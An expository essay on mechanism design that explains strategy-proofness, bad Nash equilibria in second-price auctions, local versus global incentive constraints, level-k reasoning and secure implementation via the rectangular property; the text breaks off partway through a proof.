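# Truthful Reporting When Some Agents Are Naive and Others Strategic

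## Reports, incentives and two kinds of agent

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies collective decisions when the relevant facts are known only to people who may have reason to misstate them. For example, a town considering a bridge wants to know what it is worth to each resident. Only the residents know, and a resident who expects to pay in proportion to her answer has a reason to understate the bridge's value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages.

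Whether people tell the truth to such a mechanism depends partly on what they think everyone else is doing. Some people consider only whether they would gain by lying if everyone else were honest. Others try to predict what everyone else will report, true or false, and choose their own report accordingly. A mechanism can work perfectly with the first kind of person and fail badly with the second, and a designer often cannot tell which kind she is facing.

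### Types, outcomes and equilibria

Each participant is called an agent, and an agent's private information is called its type. In an auction, a bidder's type is what the object is worth to that bidder. We write $\theta_i$ for the type of agent $i$ and $\theta$ for the full list of types. A social choice function $f$ gives the outcome the designer wants for each possible $\theta$. The designer cannot apply $f$ to the true types because she does not know $\theta$, so she sets up a mechanism, a game whose outcome depends on the agents' messages. In a direct mechanism, each agent's message is a report of its own type. The direct mechanism for $f$ applies $f$ to the reports as if they were true, although agents can misreport their types.

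Three concepts from game theory help predict what the agents will do. A best reply is a message that does at least as well for the agent as any other message, given what the others send. A dominant strategy is a message that is a best reply whatever the others send, so an agent who has one doesn't need to predict the others' messages. A Nash equilibrium is a list of messages, one per agent, in which each message is a best reply to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing only their own message.

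A social choice function is strategy-proof when truthful reporting is a dominant strategy in its direct mechanism. In symbols, let $r_i$ be any report agent $i$ might make, let $r_{-i}$ be any reports by the others, and let $u_i$ measure how much agent $i$, with true type $\theta_i$, likes an outcome. Strategy-proofness requires that, for every agent and every possible $r_i$ and $r_{-i}$,

$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i, r_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big).$$

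The sign is "at least as large as", so truth may tie with a lie. Most of the trouble below comes from ties.

The revelation principle shows that direct mechanisms are enough for many purposes. Given any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, a designer can build a new mechanism that collects types and then sends, on each agent's behalf, the message that an agent of that type sends in the old equilibrium. Lying to the new mechanism has the same effect as sending the wrong message in the old one, which by assumption does not benefit the agent. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it leads to the same outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the new mechanism may also have other equilibria, which may produce outcomes the designer does not want.

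### A second-price auction, worked through

The gap is easiest to see in an auction for one object. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed that the winner pay the second-highest bid instead of her own. Suppose the only bidders are Ann, who values the object at 10, and Bob, who values it at 6, and each knows both values. The designer wants whoever values the object most to win it and pay the other bidder's value, so Ann should win and pay 6. A coin toss settles ties.

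Bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy here. Let $p$ be any bid by Bob. If $p$ is below 10, Ann wants to win, since she gets something worth 10 for $p$. Bidding 10 wins, and no other bid gets her a lower price, because Bob's bid sets the price. If $p$ is above 10, winning would cost her more than the object is worth, and bidding 10 ensures that she loses. If $p$ is exactly 10, her payoff is 0 whether she wins or loses. The same argument works for Bob, with 6 in place of 10.

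The dominance is weak, though, because in many situations a false bid does exactly as well as the true one. In an example from Bonanno's textbook, *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), an oil company values a drilling right at $30 million, and bids must be made in coarse steps. A bid of $40 million is fully equivalent to the honest bid, and so equally dominant.

Now suppose Ann bids 0 and Bob bids 20, so Bob wins and pays 0. This is an equilibrium if neither can gain by changing their own bid while the other's stays fixed.

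| Change from bids of 0 (Ann) and 20 (Bob) | Winner | Price | Payoff to the bidder who changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann stays at 0 | Bob | 0 | 0 |
| Ann bids her true value, 10 | Bob | 10 | 0 |
| Ann bids 25 | Ann | 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Bob stays at 20 | Bob | 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Bob bids his true value, 6 | Bob | 0 | 6 |
| Bob bids 0 | coin toss | 0 | 3 on average |

Ann can win only by matching or beating Bob's bid of 20, and then she pays 20 for something worth 10 to her. Any lower bid leaves her payoff at 0. Bob gets the object for nothing and cannot do better. Neither gains by changing only their own bid, so these two lies form a Nash equilibrium. The object goes to Bob, who values it at 6, and the seller collects 0 instead of the 6 that truthful bidding would have brought in. Bochet and Tumennasan (2016), in *Prevalence of Truthtelling and Implementation*, call such an equilibrium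 bad because its outcome differs from the one the social choice function prescribes.

The bids 0 and 20 are only one example. Any pair in which Ann bids 6 or less and Bob bids 10 or more is an equilibrium that Bob wins. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, plot all the equilibria of the two-bidder auction and find two large regions, one where the bidder with the higher value wins and one where the other bidder wins. Even in the first region, the price can differ from the one truthful bidding would give. If Ann bids 12 and Bob bids 9, for example, they are in equilibrium and Ann wins, but she pays 9 instead of the 6 she would pay if both bid truthfully. A designer who also cares about the price has to count most of that region as bad. Adding bidders doesn't remove the bad equilibria. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives a version in which all values lie between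 0 and 1, one bidder always bids 1, and everyone else always bids 0.

One can fairly object that no sensible person would play this way. *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (2012), a study of the auctions that sell advertising slots, calls such an equilibrium "very artificial" because the low-value bidder has to overbid, which is never better than bidding honestly and sometimes worse. Its analysis assumes that advertisers do not overbid. Ann would lose nothing by bidding her true value of 10, and Bob would then pay 10 for an object worth 6 to him. The equilibrium holds only because Ann, who would also gain nothing by switching, does not switch.

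But overbidding is not rare among real people. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, by Nishimura, Cason, Saijo and Ikeda, reports auctions in which both bidders knew both values, and the low-value bidder bid above value about half the time. The object goes to the wrong person only if the high-value bidder also bids less than the low-value bidder, but "nobody would ever bid that" is still a weak defence. In some auctions outside the laboratory, bidders also seem to have settled on an equilibrium that hurts the seller. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes auctions of a divisible good at a uniform price, where each bidder bids aggressively for anything less than its expected share, which deters the others, and everyone buys at a low price. It cites the economist Paul Klemperer's view that this kind of tacit collusion plagued the British electricity market. Those auctions are not strategy-proof,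 so the parallel with Vickrey's is only partial.

### Naive and strategic bidders

A naive agent reports truthfully by default and lies only if it would gain by lying when the others report truthfully. A strategic agent chooses a best reply to the reports it expects from the others, whether or not those reports are true.

A naive agent here is rational but does not suspect that the others might be lying. Economists study a similar agent in models of level-k reasoning, where a level-0 agent acts on instinct and an agent at each higher level best-replies to agents one level below. In *Level-k Mechanism Design*, de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016) study mechanisms for such agents, and in one version the instinct is to tell the truth. They defend that choice by arguing that experiments with direct mechanisms support it and that the truth is a salient answer when someone asks for your type. They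 add that a designer may find truth easier to suggest to people than any other starting point.

When the instinctive report is the truth, a level-1 agent is nearly the same as the naive agent. However, it doesn't know the others' types, so it averages over what it believes they might be. It may also pick any report that ties for best, whereas the naive agent reports the truth unless another report is strictly better.

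Bidders in the auction can be of either kind. If Ann and Bob are both naive, each checks whether lying would help if the other bids truthfully, and finds that it wouldn't. Ann bids 10 and Bob bids 6, so Ann wins and pays 6, as the designer wanted.

If both bidders are strategic and each correctly foresees the other's bid, their bids form a Nash equilibrium. This may be the truthful one, but it may just as well be bids of 0 and 20, and nothing in the auction's rules steers them away from that outcome.

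Now suppose that Ann is strategic and Bob is naive. Bob bids 6. If Ann foresees this, any bid above 6 is a best reply, and all such bids give the right outcome, including the price. If she wrongly expects Bob to bid 20, she may bid 0, since that seems as good as any other losing bid. Bob then wins the object with his honest bid of 6 and pays nothing. Ann would regret her bid on seeing his, so this is a mistake rather than an equilibrium, and bidding truthfully would have prevented it.

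In the remaining case, Ann is naive and bids 10, while Bob is strategic and knows her bid. Bob cannot profit by winning, so every bid below 10 is a best reply for him and gives him 0. Ann wins, as she should, and pays Bob's bid. She keeps the whole 10 if he bids 0, 4 if he bids his true value of 6, and 1 if he bids 9. Bob can therefore move 9 units of money between Ann and the seller without changing his own payoff, and we cannot predict which of these bids he will choose by assuming that he looks after his own payoff.

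People do use this power to raise the price the winner pays. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, isolated it in a laboratory auction. Subjects made an opening bid, learned the highest opening bid, then made a final bid. The winner paid the second-highest final bid, and losers could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price. A subject who did not want to win could therefore push up the winner's price with no risk of winning by accident. When subjects were not trying to win, nearly 70 percent of their choices either left the price alone or raised it as far as possible. Five subjects raised it as far as possible at every opportunity, and six never raised it.

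### Two meanings of "local"

The naive agent's check is a local one, but the word has two meanings in this area that are easy to confuse.

A check can be local because only one agent departs from the truth. Everyone else reports truthfully, so Bob reports 6, while Ann considers every possible lie, however large. This is the check the naive agent makes. A check can also be local because the lies are small. Ann then considers reports such as 9.9 or 10.1, or the neighbouring entry if types come in a list, but not 20. The term "local incentive constraint" uses this second meaning and requires that no small or adjacent misreport beats the truth.

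An agent who tries only small lies may stay honest when a naive agent would lie. Suppose the auctioneer adds a gift of 5 for anyone who bids 20 or more. If Bob bids 6, Ann gains nothing by changing her truthful bid of 10 to 9 or 11, so she stays honest if she tries only small lies. A naive agent in her place finds the bid of 20, which still wins at a price of 6 and brings in the extra 5. In Vickrey's auction without the gift, neither kind of agent finds a profitable lie. Checking for profitable lies, small or large, does not detect the equilibrium at 0 and 20, because it examines only departures from the truthful profile, which is far from that equilibrium.

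### Three demands on a mechanism

A designer who may face either kind of agent must first ensure that a naive agent cannot gain by lying when everyone else is honest. Otherwise, even the agents most disposed to honesty will stop reporting truthfully. The second-price auction meets this requirement.

She also needs the strategic agents to have no bad equilibrium, and the auction doesn't meet this requirement. Saijo and colleagues define secure implementation as requiring a dominant strategy that gives the right outcome and the right outcome in every Nash equilibrium. They require the dominant strategy because otherwise an agent's best reply depends on guesses about the others, which may be wrong, as Ann's were when she expected 20 from an honest Bob. They add the condition on Nash equilibria because agents who have a dominant strategy may still settle on lies that none of them has reason to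 abandon.

The last requirement is that groups can do no harm. So far, agents have moved one at a time, but Bochet and Tumennasan point out that parents discuss school applications before submitting them, and patients can likewise discuss their preferences over donor organs. Agents who talk can agree to return to the truth together, which may get them out of a bad equilibrium, but they can also agree to lie. In the auction, Bob can lower his truthful bid of 6 to 0 at no cost to himself, which saves Ann 6 that they can split.

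## What a naive agent's check of the truth guarantees

Before lying, a naive agent checks whether the lie would benefit it if everyone else were honest. If a designer finds a rule under which no such lie is ever beneficial, whatever the agents' true types are, naive agents will be honest. When each agent cares only about the outcome and its own type, which economists call private values, the rule is also strategy-proof, meaning that truth is a best reply even when other agents lie.

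In the auction, for example, Ann values the object at 10, and Bob values it at 6 but bids 20. If Bob really valued it at 20, his bid would be honest, and a naive Ann would find that no bid would give her a higher payoff than bidding 10. Her payoff depends only on her own value and the two bids, which are the same whether or not Bob is lying, so no bid does better against the lying Bob either.

The general argument is just as short. Let $r_{-i}$ be any reports by the agents other than $i$. In a direct mechanism every report is a possible type, so there is some list of true types in which $r_{-i}$ is the truth. The naive check at that list gives

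$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i, r_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big)$$

for every lie $r_i$. Nothing in the inequality depends on whether $r_{-i}$ is true, and $r_{-i}$ could have been anything, so this is strategy-proofness. Archer and Kleinberg (2008), in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces*, make the same reduction. Once we fix everyone else's reports, the remaining agent faces a one-player mechanism, and the full mechanism is truthful exactly when all of these one-player mechanisms are.

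The argument requires that every combination of types be possible and that values be private. It can fail without private values. Suppose Ann and Bob have each surveyed half of an oil field, which is worth the sum of their estimates to Ann. The designer sells it to Ann for 10 if the reported estimates add up to at least 10, and Bob gets nothing either way. If Bob is honest, Ann should be honest too, because she then buys only when the field is worth the price. But suppose Ann's estimate is 4, Bob's is 3, and Bob reports 8. If Ann is honest, she pays 10 for a field worth 7, so she would do better to report 0 and not buy it.

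### When truth pays only on average

An agent who doesn't know the others' types can run the check only on average, over the types it believes they might have. Economists call a rule Bayesian incentive compatible if truthful reporting passes this averaged check for every agent, but such a rule need not be strategy-proof.

For example, suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and neither knows the other's. The higher report wins, and the winner pays half of their own report. If the other bidder is honest, a bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ wins with probability $r/100$ and so earns, on average,

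$$\frac{r}{100}\left(v - \frac{r}{2}\right),$$

which is largest at $r = v$. A bidder with a value of 80 earns 32 on average by being honest, but only 30 by reporting either 60 or 100.

Suppose she learns that the other bidder's value is 20. If she reports truthfully, she wins the object for 40 and gains 40, but if she reports 30, she wins it for 15 and gains 65. She should also lie if she expects the other bidder to report half his value. His report is then at most 50, so she can report 50, win for 25 and gain 55. Truthful reporting gave her the highest average gain only because she knew nothing about his value and expected him to report it truthfully.

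*Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (2024) reaches the general conclusion that incentive compatibility is at least as hard to satisfy when agents know more about each other. An agent who knows all the other agents' types has only one case to average over, so incentive compatibility must again be checked at every profile (a list with one report per agent).

### Agents who try only small lies

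Some agents don't consider every lie. *Local-global equivalence in voting models* (Kumar, Roy and colleagues, 2021) cites as motivation an experiment by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi in which subjects rolled a die in private and earned money according to the number they reported. About 39 percent were fully honest, 20 percent told the most profitable lie, and the rest lied partially. A designer may also be able to detect and punish large lies, so that only small ones remain a concern.

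It would be valuable in voting if naive agents let the designer use rules that are not strategy-proof. When there are three or more possible winners and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof deterministic rules are dictatorships (the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem).

Carroll (2012), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, shows that this hope fails in many standard settings, because a rule that satisfies all the local incentive constraints also satisfies the full ones. His local constraints require each type to have some neighbourhood in which it can't gain by imitating its neighbours and they can't gain by imitating it.

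Carroll gives an example that shows why the second half is needed. There are two outcomes, and a perverse rule gives the agent whichever one it reports liking less, with a fixed choice if it reports indifference. An agent with even a slight preference gets the wrong outcome if it tells the truth, and a small enough lie doesn't change which outcome it reports liking less, so the result is the same. An indifferent agent has nothing to gain from lying. So no type gains from a sufficiently small lie, even though the rule is terrible. But the rule violates the constraints in the other direction, because some types very close to indifference would gain by claiming to be exactly indifferent.

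### The argument along a line of types

Carroll's main result covers convex type spaces, in which any weighted average of two possible types is also a possible type. The proof combines many small lies into a large one. Holding the other agents' reports fixed, we can describe an agent's type as a list of numbers giving its value for each possible outcome. Let $g(t)$ be the list of outcome probabilities when the agent reports $t$. An agent of type $s$ who reports $t$ has expected utility $s \cdot g(t)$, the sum of each value times its probability. We want to show that type $s$ can't gain by reporting a distant type $t$.

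1. Draw the straight line from $s$ to $t$. Its points are $s_\alpha = (1-\alpha)s + \alpha t$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. Convexity makes every point a possible type.

2. Cut the line into finitely many pieces, short enough for the local constraints to hold in both directions between the two ends of each piece. Let one piece run from $s_a$ to $s_b$, with $a < b$.

3. Write down the two local constraints. Neither end gains by imitating the other:

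$$s_a \cdot \big(g(s_a) - g(s_b)\big) \ge 0, \qquad s_b \cdot \big(g(s_b) - g(s_a)\big) \ge 0.$$

4. Multiply the first inequality by $b$ and the second by $a$, then add them. The distant type $t$ cancels, because $b s_a - a s_b = (b-a)s$. Dividing by $b-a$ leaves

$$s \cdot \big(g(s_a) - g(s_b)\big) \ge 0.$$

5. Add up these inequalities over all the pieces. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving $s \cdot g(s) \ge s \cdot g(t)$. The large lie doesn't pay.

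Step 4 is the key step. It combines the local constraints, which concern what types $s_a$ and $s_b$ want, to infer something about what $s$ wants. This is intuitive in an auction. If someone who values the object at 7 won't accept a lower chance of winning in return for the saving from reporting 6, then Ann, who values it at 10, won't accept that trade either.

Carroll extends the result to rules with payments. The result also holds for the averaged check if the agents' types are independent, so that an agent's own type doesn't change what it expects from the others.

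The theorem is about the rule as a whole, so an individual agent may have a profitable large lie and no profitable small one. Ann is such an agent in the auction with a gift of 5 for any bid of 20 or more. But if values can range up to 20, a bidder with a value of 19.9 can get the gift by exaggerating slightly. The designer can therefore find the flaw by checking small lies, as long as she checks them for every type.

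Archer and Kleinberg proved a related result earlier, in "Truthful germs are contagious". They start with a rule for who gets what and ask whether any payments would make it truthful. If the type space is convex and every type has a neighbourhood in which some payments make truth optimal, then a single payment scheme works everywhere, even if the local schemes all differ. The hard part is fitting the local schemes together. The price differences around any closed loop of types must add up to zero, or no single price list will work. Archer and Kleinberg prove this for small triangles of types and build the larger loops out of triangles. They need a stronger condition on each neighbourhood than Carroll does, because no type in it may gain by imitating any other, whereas Carroll's constraints link only the central type to the rest.

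### Gaps between types

Without convexity, the line from $s$ to $t$ may pass through types that don't exist, and then the argument fails. Suppose an agent values an object at either between 1 and 2 or between 9 and 10. The designer gives the object away to anyone who reports 2 or less and gives nothing to anyone who reports 9 or more. An agent with a value of 10 gains nothing by reporting 9.5, but by reporting 1 it gets something worth 10 for free. If values between 2 and 9 were possible, the rule would have to stop giving the object away at some value, and an agent just above that value would gain by reporting a slightly lower value.

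Treating 2 and 9 as neighbours would expose this flaw, but comparing neighbours across a gap isn't always enough. Carroll gives an example with four outcomes, here called w, x, y and z, in which an agent must have one of only three possible rankings. The table shows the chance of each outcome after each report.

| Reported ranking, best first | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, x, y, z | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
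| x, w, y, z | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| z, x, w, y | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

No agent gains by reporting the ranking in the next row up or down, whatever numerical values lie behind its ranking. But an agent can gain by reporting a ranking two rows away. If an agent with the first ranking values w at 10, x at 3, y at 2 and z at 1, it gets 4.25 on average by reporting honestly, 2.5 by reporting the second ranking and 5.5 by reporting the third. Between the second and third rankings, z moves from last place to first. If the agent could also hold the two rankings in between, in which z moves up one place at a time, Carroll's theorem would apply, and any rule that passed all the local checks would also pass the longer ones.

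Designers sometimes create gaps themselves by having a computer check incentives on a coarse sample of types. Lundy and Fu (2020), in *Limitations of Incentive Compatibility on Discrete Type Spaces*, show that in some settings where types have several dimensions, a rule can be strategy-proof on the sample but have no strategy-proof extension to the types in between.

Convexity isn't strictly necessary. *Convex Choice* (2024) instead studies the condition that the types making the same choice from a menu form a convex set. This condition is, in a suitable sense, necessary for local constraints to imply full ones. It is also sufficient when preferences are strict, but it can fail to be sufficient when types are indifferent between options.

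### Small lies about rankings

Voters and school applicants usually report a ranking, so a small lie swaps two neighbouring entries. Carroll proves that checking these swaps is enough to rule out every profitable lie when all rankings are possible or when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the outcomes lie along a line and each voter likes an outcome less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. His result allows rules that use chance. Sato (2013), in *A sufficient condition for the equivalence of strategy-proofness and nonmanipulability by preferences*, studies agents who are reluctant to tell large lies and reaches the same conclusion for these two domains. He writes that every result about strategy-proofness on them still holds if we consider only swaps of neighbouring entries. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore also applies to agents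 who tell only these small lies.

The result also applies to agents with little computing power. A voter with ten candidates to rank has over 3.6 million possible lies but only nine adjacent swaps. Carroll uses this to argue against protecting elections with rules that are too complicated to manipulate. If the outcome is easy to compute, a voter can try every swap, and under any rule that isn't strategy-proof, this search will find a beneficial lie in some instances.

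Kumar and colleagues show exactly when the local check is enough for rules that don't use chance. In their model, the designer chooses which rankings count as neighbours, and a graph joins those rankings. One of their examples has five rankings in a row, each differing from the next by one swap. Outcome a is above b in the first ranking, below it in the middle three, and above it again in the fifth. The rule picks a for the first ranking and b for the others. No agent gains by reporting a neighbouring ranking, but an agent with the fifth ranking prefers a to b and can get a by reporting the first.

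Preventing small lies may not prevent large ones if two outcomes trade places and then trade back along the path from one ranking to another. Kumar and colleagues' condition, Property L, requires that for any two rankings and any outcome a, some path between the rankings avoids such a double swap between a and any outcome that the starting ranking places below a. To see why this suffices, suppose an agent could gain by a large lie, and let a be the best outcome it could get by any report. Follow the path from its true ranking to a report that yields a, and find the last point where the outcome changes from some b to a. The local constraints imply that b is above a just before that point and below it just after. But the agent's true ranking also puts a above b, so the two have traded places and traded back, which Property L forbids. Kumar and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary,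 though it isn't sufficient for rules that use chance.

In *Local global equivalence for unanimous social choice functions* (2021), the same economists consider rules that pick an outcome whenever everyone ranks it first. Under a weaker condition on the possible rankings, any such rule that doesn't use chance and passes the local check is group strategy-proof, meaning that no group of agents can gain by lying together.

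### Reasoning that starts from the truth

A naive agent reasons only one step from the truth, while level-k agents may reason further. Because the designer can't tell how deeply each agent reasons, De Clippel, Saran and Serrano want a mechanism that gives the right outcome for every mixture of levels from 1 up to some limit of at least 2.

De Clippel and colleagues find that this requires a slightly stronger version of the averaged check. Truth must do at least as well on average as any lie, and strictly better than any lie that could change the outcome for some types of the other agents. Suppose a level-2 agent expects everyone else to behave as level-1 agents. The mechanism works for that mixture, so the agent expects the right outcome for its own type. It could get the right outcome for a different type by acting as that type would. It chose not to, so the lie can't be better on average.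 If the lie were equally good, the agent might well tell it, and the outcome would still have to be right, which is possible only if the lie changes nothing.

The same condition is enough when the agents' reasoning starts from truthful reporting. A level-1 agent expects the others to be honest, so its best replies are the truth and perhaps some lies that never affect the outcome. A level-2 agent therefore faces reports that lead to the same outcomes as honest ones, and it has the same best replies. The same argument applies at every higher level.

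This is encouraging for the second-price auction. Suppose neither bidder knows the other's value and each thinks that anything from 0 to 20 is equally likely. If Bob values the object at 6 and bids 9, he loses money whenever Ann's bid falls between 6 and 9, so he strictly prefers his honest bid. The same is true for Ann, and bidders whose reasoning starts from honest bids will bid honestly however deeply they reason. There is still an equilibrium in which Bob always bids 20 and Ann always bids 0, and the bidders avoid it only because their reasoning starts from honest bids.

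A different starting point can greatly change behaviour. De Clippel and colleagues discuss an example by Vincent Crawford in which a buyer and a seller trade at the average of their two offers if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. Values and costs lie between 0 and 1. A level-1 trader expects the other to name a number in that range at random, so a level-1 buyer bids two-thirds of her value and a level-1 seller never asks for less than one-third. A buyer with a value of 0.5 therefore has an expected gain of zero against a level-1 seller, and would do better to imitate a buyer with a value of 0.75. A designer who knew that everyone was at level 1 could achieve outcomes like this one that fail even the averaged check. She could not do so if she also had to allow for level 2 and wanted the same outcome whatever the mixture of levels.

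Truth may also be a more natural starting point if every agent does at least as well under honesty as in any other equilibrium, because the agents then have a common reason to settle on it. Bochet and Tumennasan discuss the dominance of truth-telling in a 2020 article on the structure of Nash equilibria. Ann and Bob have no such common reason in their auction, at least when each knows the other's value, because Bob gains 6 from the bids of 0 and 20 and nothing from honest bidding.

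### When several agents already lie

Three voters choose by majority between a park and a car park, and all three prefer the park. The rule is strategy-proof, since voting for the option you like less can never help you. But if all three vote for the car park, it wins, and no voter can change that alone. The naive check starts from three honest votes and changes one at a time, so it covers three of the seven other profiles and misses the one in which all three lie. The share of profiles it covers shrinks quickly as the number of agents and possible reports grows. With ten agents and 21 possible reports each, it covers 200 of nearly 17 trillion profiles.

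Strategy-proofness implies that each voter in the unanimous lie could return to the truth without being worse off. But it doesn't guarantee that any of them would be better off, because the inequality that defines it allows ties.

Unanimous lies are also a problem when the agents all know the same facts and the designer asks each of them for the whole truth. *Direct Implementation* points out that honesty is easy to make an equilibrium when there are at least three agents. For example, the designer can act on any account that all the agents, or all but one, agree on. One agent then can't change the outcome by departing from what the others all report, so telling the same lie is an equilibrium too.

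Payments can sometimes break such ties. For agents with independent types and finitely many possible reports, *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) changes only a mechanism's payments and proves that truth becomes the only equilibrium once a parameter in the new payments is large enough. A designer who cares about the payments themselves may not be able to do this, as in the auction, where the winner is supposed to pay exactly what the object is worth to the other bidder.

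## Secure implementation and the rectangular property

Under a strategy-proof rule no lie beats the truth, but some lies tie with it, and several such lies together can produce the wrong outcome. Saijo and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard. A mechanism securely implements a social choice function $f$ if it meets two conditions for every possible list of true types $\theta$:

1. The agents have dominant strategies that lead to $f(\theta)$.
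2. Every Nash equilibrium leads to $f(\theta)$.

Both conditions concern outcomes, so agents may lie in equilibrium as long as their lies don't change the outcome. Suppose two flatmates, Mia and Leo, divide three rooms, and neither is indifferent between any two of them. Mia gets the room she ranks first, and Leo gets whichever of the other two he ranks higher. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both. In any Nash equilibrium, Mia gets her favourite room because she can secure it by ranking it first, and Leo similarly gets the remaining room he prefers. Leo might misplace Mia's room in his ranking, but this doesn't affect the allocation. The direct mechanism therefore securely implements this rule.

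### Why one mechanism should meet both conditions

A mechanism can fail even if every agent plays a dominant strategy, because an agent may have several and some may lead to the wrong outcome. Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, discusses a rule devised by Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein that gives everything to one of two people, depending on the reported tastes of a third person who never gets anything. The rule is strategy-proof, but every report is a dominant strategy for the third person, so he has no reason to report his real tastes. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example in which claiming to be an expert is a dominant strategy for a beginner.

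A more elaborate mechanism can sometimes ensure that all dominant strategies lead to the right outcome when the direct mechanism doesn't. But Rafael Repullo showed in 1985 that any such mechanism has bad Nash equilibria. He concluded that designers should give up on dominant strategies and look for mechanisms whose Nash equilibria are all good. Saijo and colleagues agree that bad equilibria are a problem but want to keep dominant strategies, since agents who have to guess what others will do may never reach an equilibrium.

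The designer can run only one mechanism, so that mechanism must have dominant strategies and also have only good equilibria. Some rules are strategy-proof and also have a mechanism that gives the right outcome in all its Nash equilibria, yet no single mechanism for them meets both requirements.

Hagiwara (2019), in *Double Implementation in Dominant Strategy Equilibria and Ex Post Equilibria*, gives another reason to care about Nash equilibria. In some experiments, subjects who did not find their dominant strategy still often ended up in a Nash equilibrium. Hagiwara explains that this happens if one of two subjects finds the dominant strategy and the other finds a best reply to it, which should be easier than finding a dominant strategy.

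When a naive Ann bids 10 in the second-price auction, a strategic Bob can set her price anywhere below 10 at no cost to himself. He couldn't do this in a secure auction, because each of his best replies would form a Nash equilibrium with Ann's honest bid and so would have to give the right outcome.

Strategic agents who wrongly predict others' reports can still end up with worse outcomes. Suppose Leo's true ranking of the rooms is B, A, C, and he expects Mia to ask for A. He may as well report A, B, C, since he expects to get B either way. If Mia actually asks for C, he gets A, whereas reporting truthfully would have gotten him B. This is why the dominant strategy is valuable, but secure implementation doesn't guarantee that he will use it.

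### Four combinations of reports

To see which rules can meet both conditions, take any list of true types $\theta$ and any list of reports $r$. With two agents, there are four combinations of true and false reports.

| | Agent 2 reports $\theta_2$ (true) | Agent 2 reports $r_2$ (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 reports $\theta_1$ (true) | $f(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ | $f(\theta_1, r_2)$ |
| Agent 1 reports $r_1$ (false) | $f(r_1, \theta_2)$ | $f(r_1, r_2)$ |

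Suppose both agents lie, which puts them in the bottom right cell. Agent 1 can return to the truth by moving up, and agent 2 by moving left. If each agent is indifferent about their own move, the rectangular property requires the bottom right outcome to be the same as the top left one.

For any number of agents, the property says that for all $\theta$ and $r$,

$$\text{if } u_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big) = u_i\big(f(\theta_i, r_{-i})\big) \text{ for every agent } i, \text{ then } f(r) = f(\theta).$$

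The rectangular property requires that if each agent, facing the others' false reports, is indifferent between its own false report and the truth, then the false reports give the same outcome as the true ones.

Here is the table for the auction in which Ann values the object at 10 and Bob values it at 6, with false bids of 0 and 20.

| | Bob bids 6 (true) | Bob bids 20 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann bids 10 (true) | Ann wins and pays 6. Payoffs: Ann 4, Bob 0 | Bob wins and pays 10. Payoffs: Ann 0, Bob −4 |
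| Ann bids 0 (false) | Bob wins and pays 0. Payoffs: Ann 0, Bob 6 | Bob wins and pays 0. Payoffs: Ann 0, Bob 6 |

From the bottom right cell, Ann can move up and still get 0, and Bob can move left and still get 6. Both are indifferent, so the rectangular property requires the bottom right outcome to match the top left one. But Bob wins and pays nothing in the bottom right cell, while Ann wins and pays 6 in the top left, so the auction violates the property. Bob would lose 4 in the top right cell, but only Ann can move them there, and she would gain nothing by it.

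### The characterisation and its proof

Saijo and colleagues prove that a rule is securely implementable if and only if it is strategy-proof and has the rectangular property.

We first show that both properties are necessary. Suppose some mechanism securely implements $f$. The mechanism can be any game, and its messages need not be reports of types. Let $g(m)$ be the outcome when the agents send messages $m$.

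1. For each agent $i$ and each type $t_i$ it might have, pick a dominant strategy $s_i(t_i)$. If the true types are $t$, then the messages $s(t)$ form a Nash equilibrium, because a dominant strategy is always a best reply. Every Nash equilibrium gives the right outcome, so $g(s(t)) = f(t)$. This holds for every list $t$.

2. Suppose agent $i$ has type $\theta_i$ and the others send the messages that are dominant for types $r_{-i}$. By step 1, agent $i$ gets the outcome $f(\theta_i, r_{-i})$ by sending $s_i(\theta_i)$, and $f(r_i, r_{-i})$ by sending $s_i(r_i)$. The first message is dominant, so the agent likes the first outcome at least as much. This is strategy-proofness.

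3. Now suppose that each agent is indifferent in the way the rectangular property describes. Let the true types be $\theta$, but let the agents send the messages $s(r)$. The best that agent $i$ can do against the others is to send its dominant message $s_i(\theta_i)$, which leads to $f(\theta_i, r_{-i})$. It is indifferent between that outcome and $f(r)$, which it gets by sending $s_i(r_i)$, so $s_i(r_i)$ is a best reply too. This is true of every agent, so $s(r)$ is a Nash equilibrium when the true types are $\theta$.

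4. Secure implementation requires this equilibrium to give $f(\theta)$. By step 1 it gives $f(r)$. So $f(r) = f(\theta)$, which is what the rectangular property demands.

For the other direction, suppose $f$ has both properties, and use its direct mechanism.

1. Strategy-proofness makes truth a dominant strategy, and truthful reports give $f(\theta)$. This is the first condition for secure implementation.

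2. Let $r$ be any Nash equilibrium when the true types are $\theta$. No agent can gain by returning to the truth, so for every agent $i$,

$$u_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big) \ge u_i\big(f(\theta_i, r_{-i})\big).$$

3. Strategy-proofness gives the opposite inequality,

$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i, r_{-i})\big) \ge u_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big),$$

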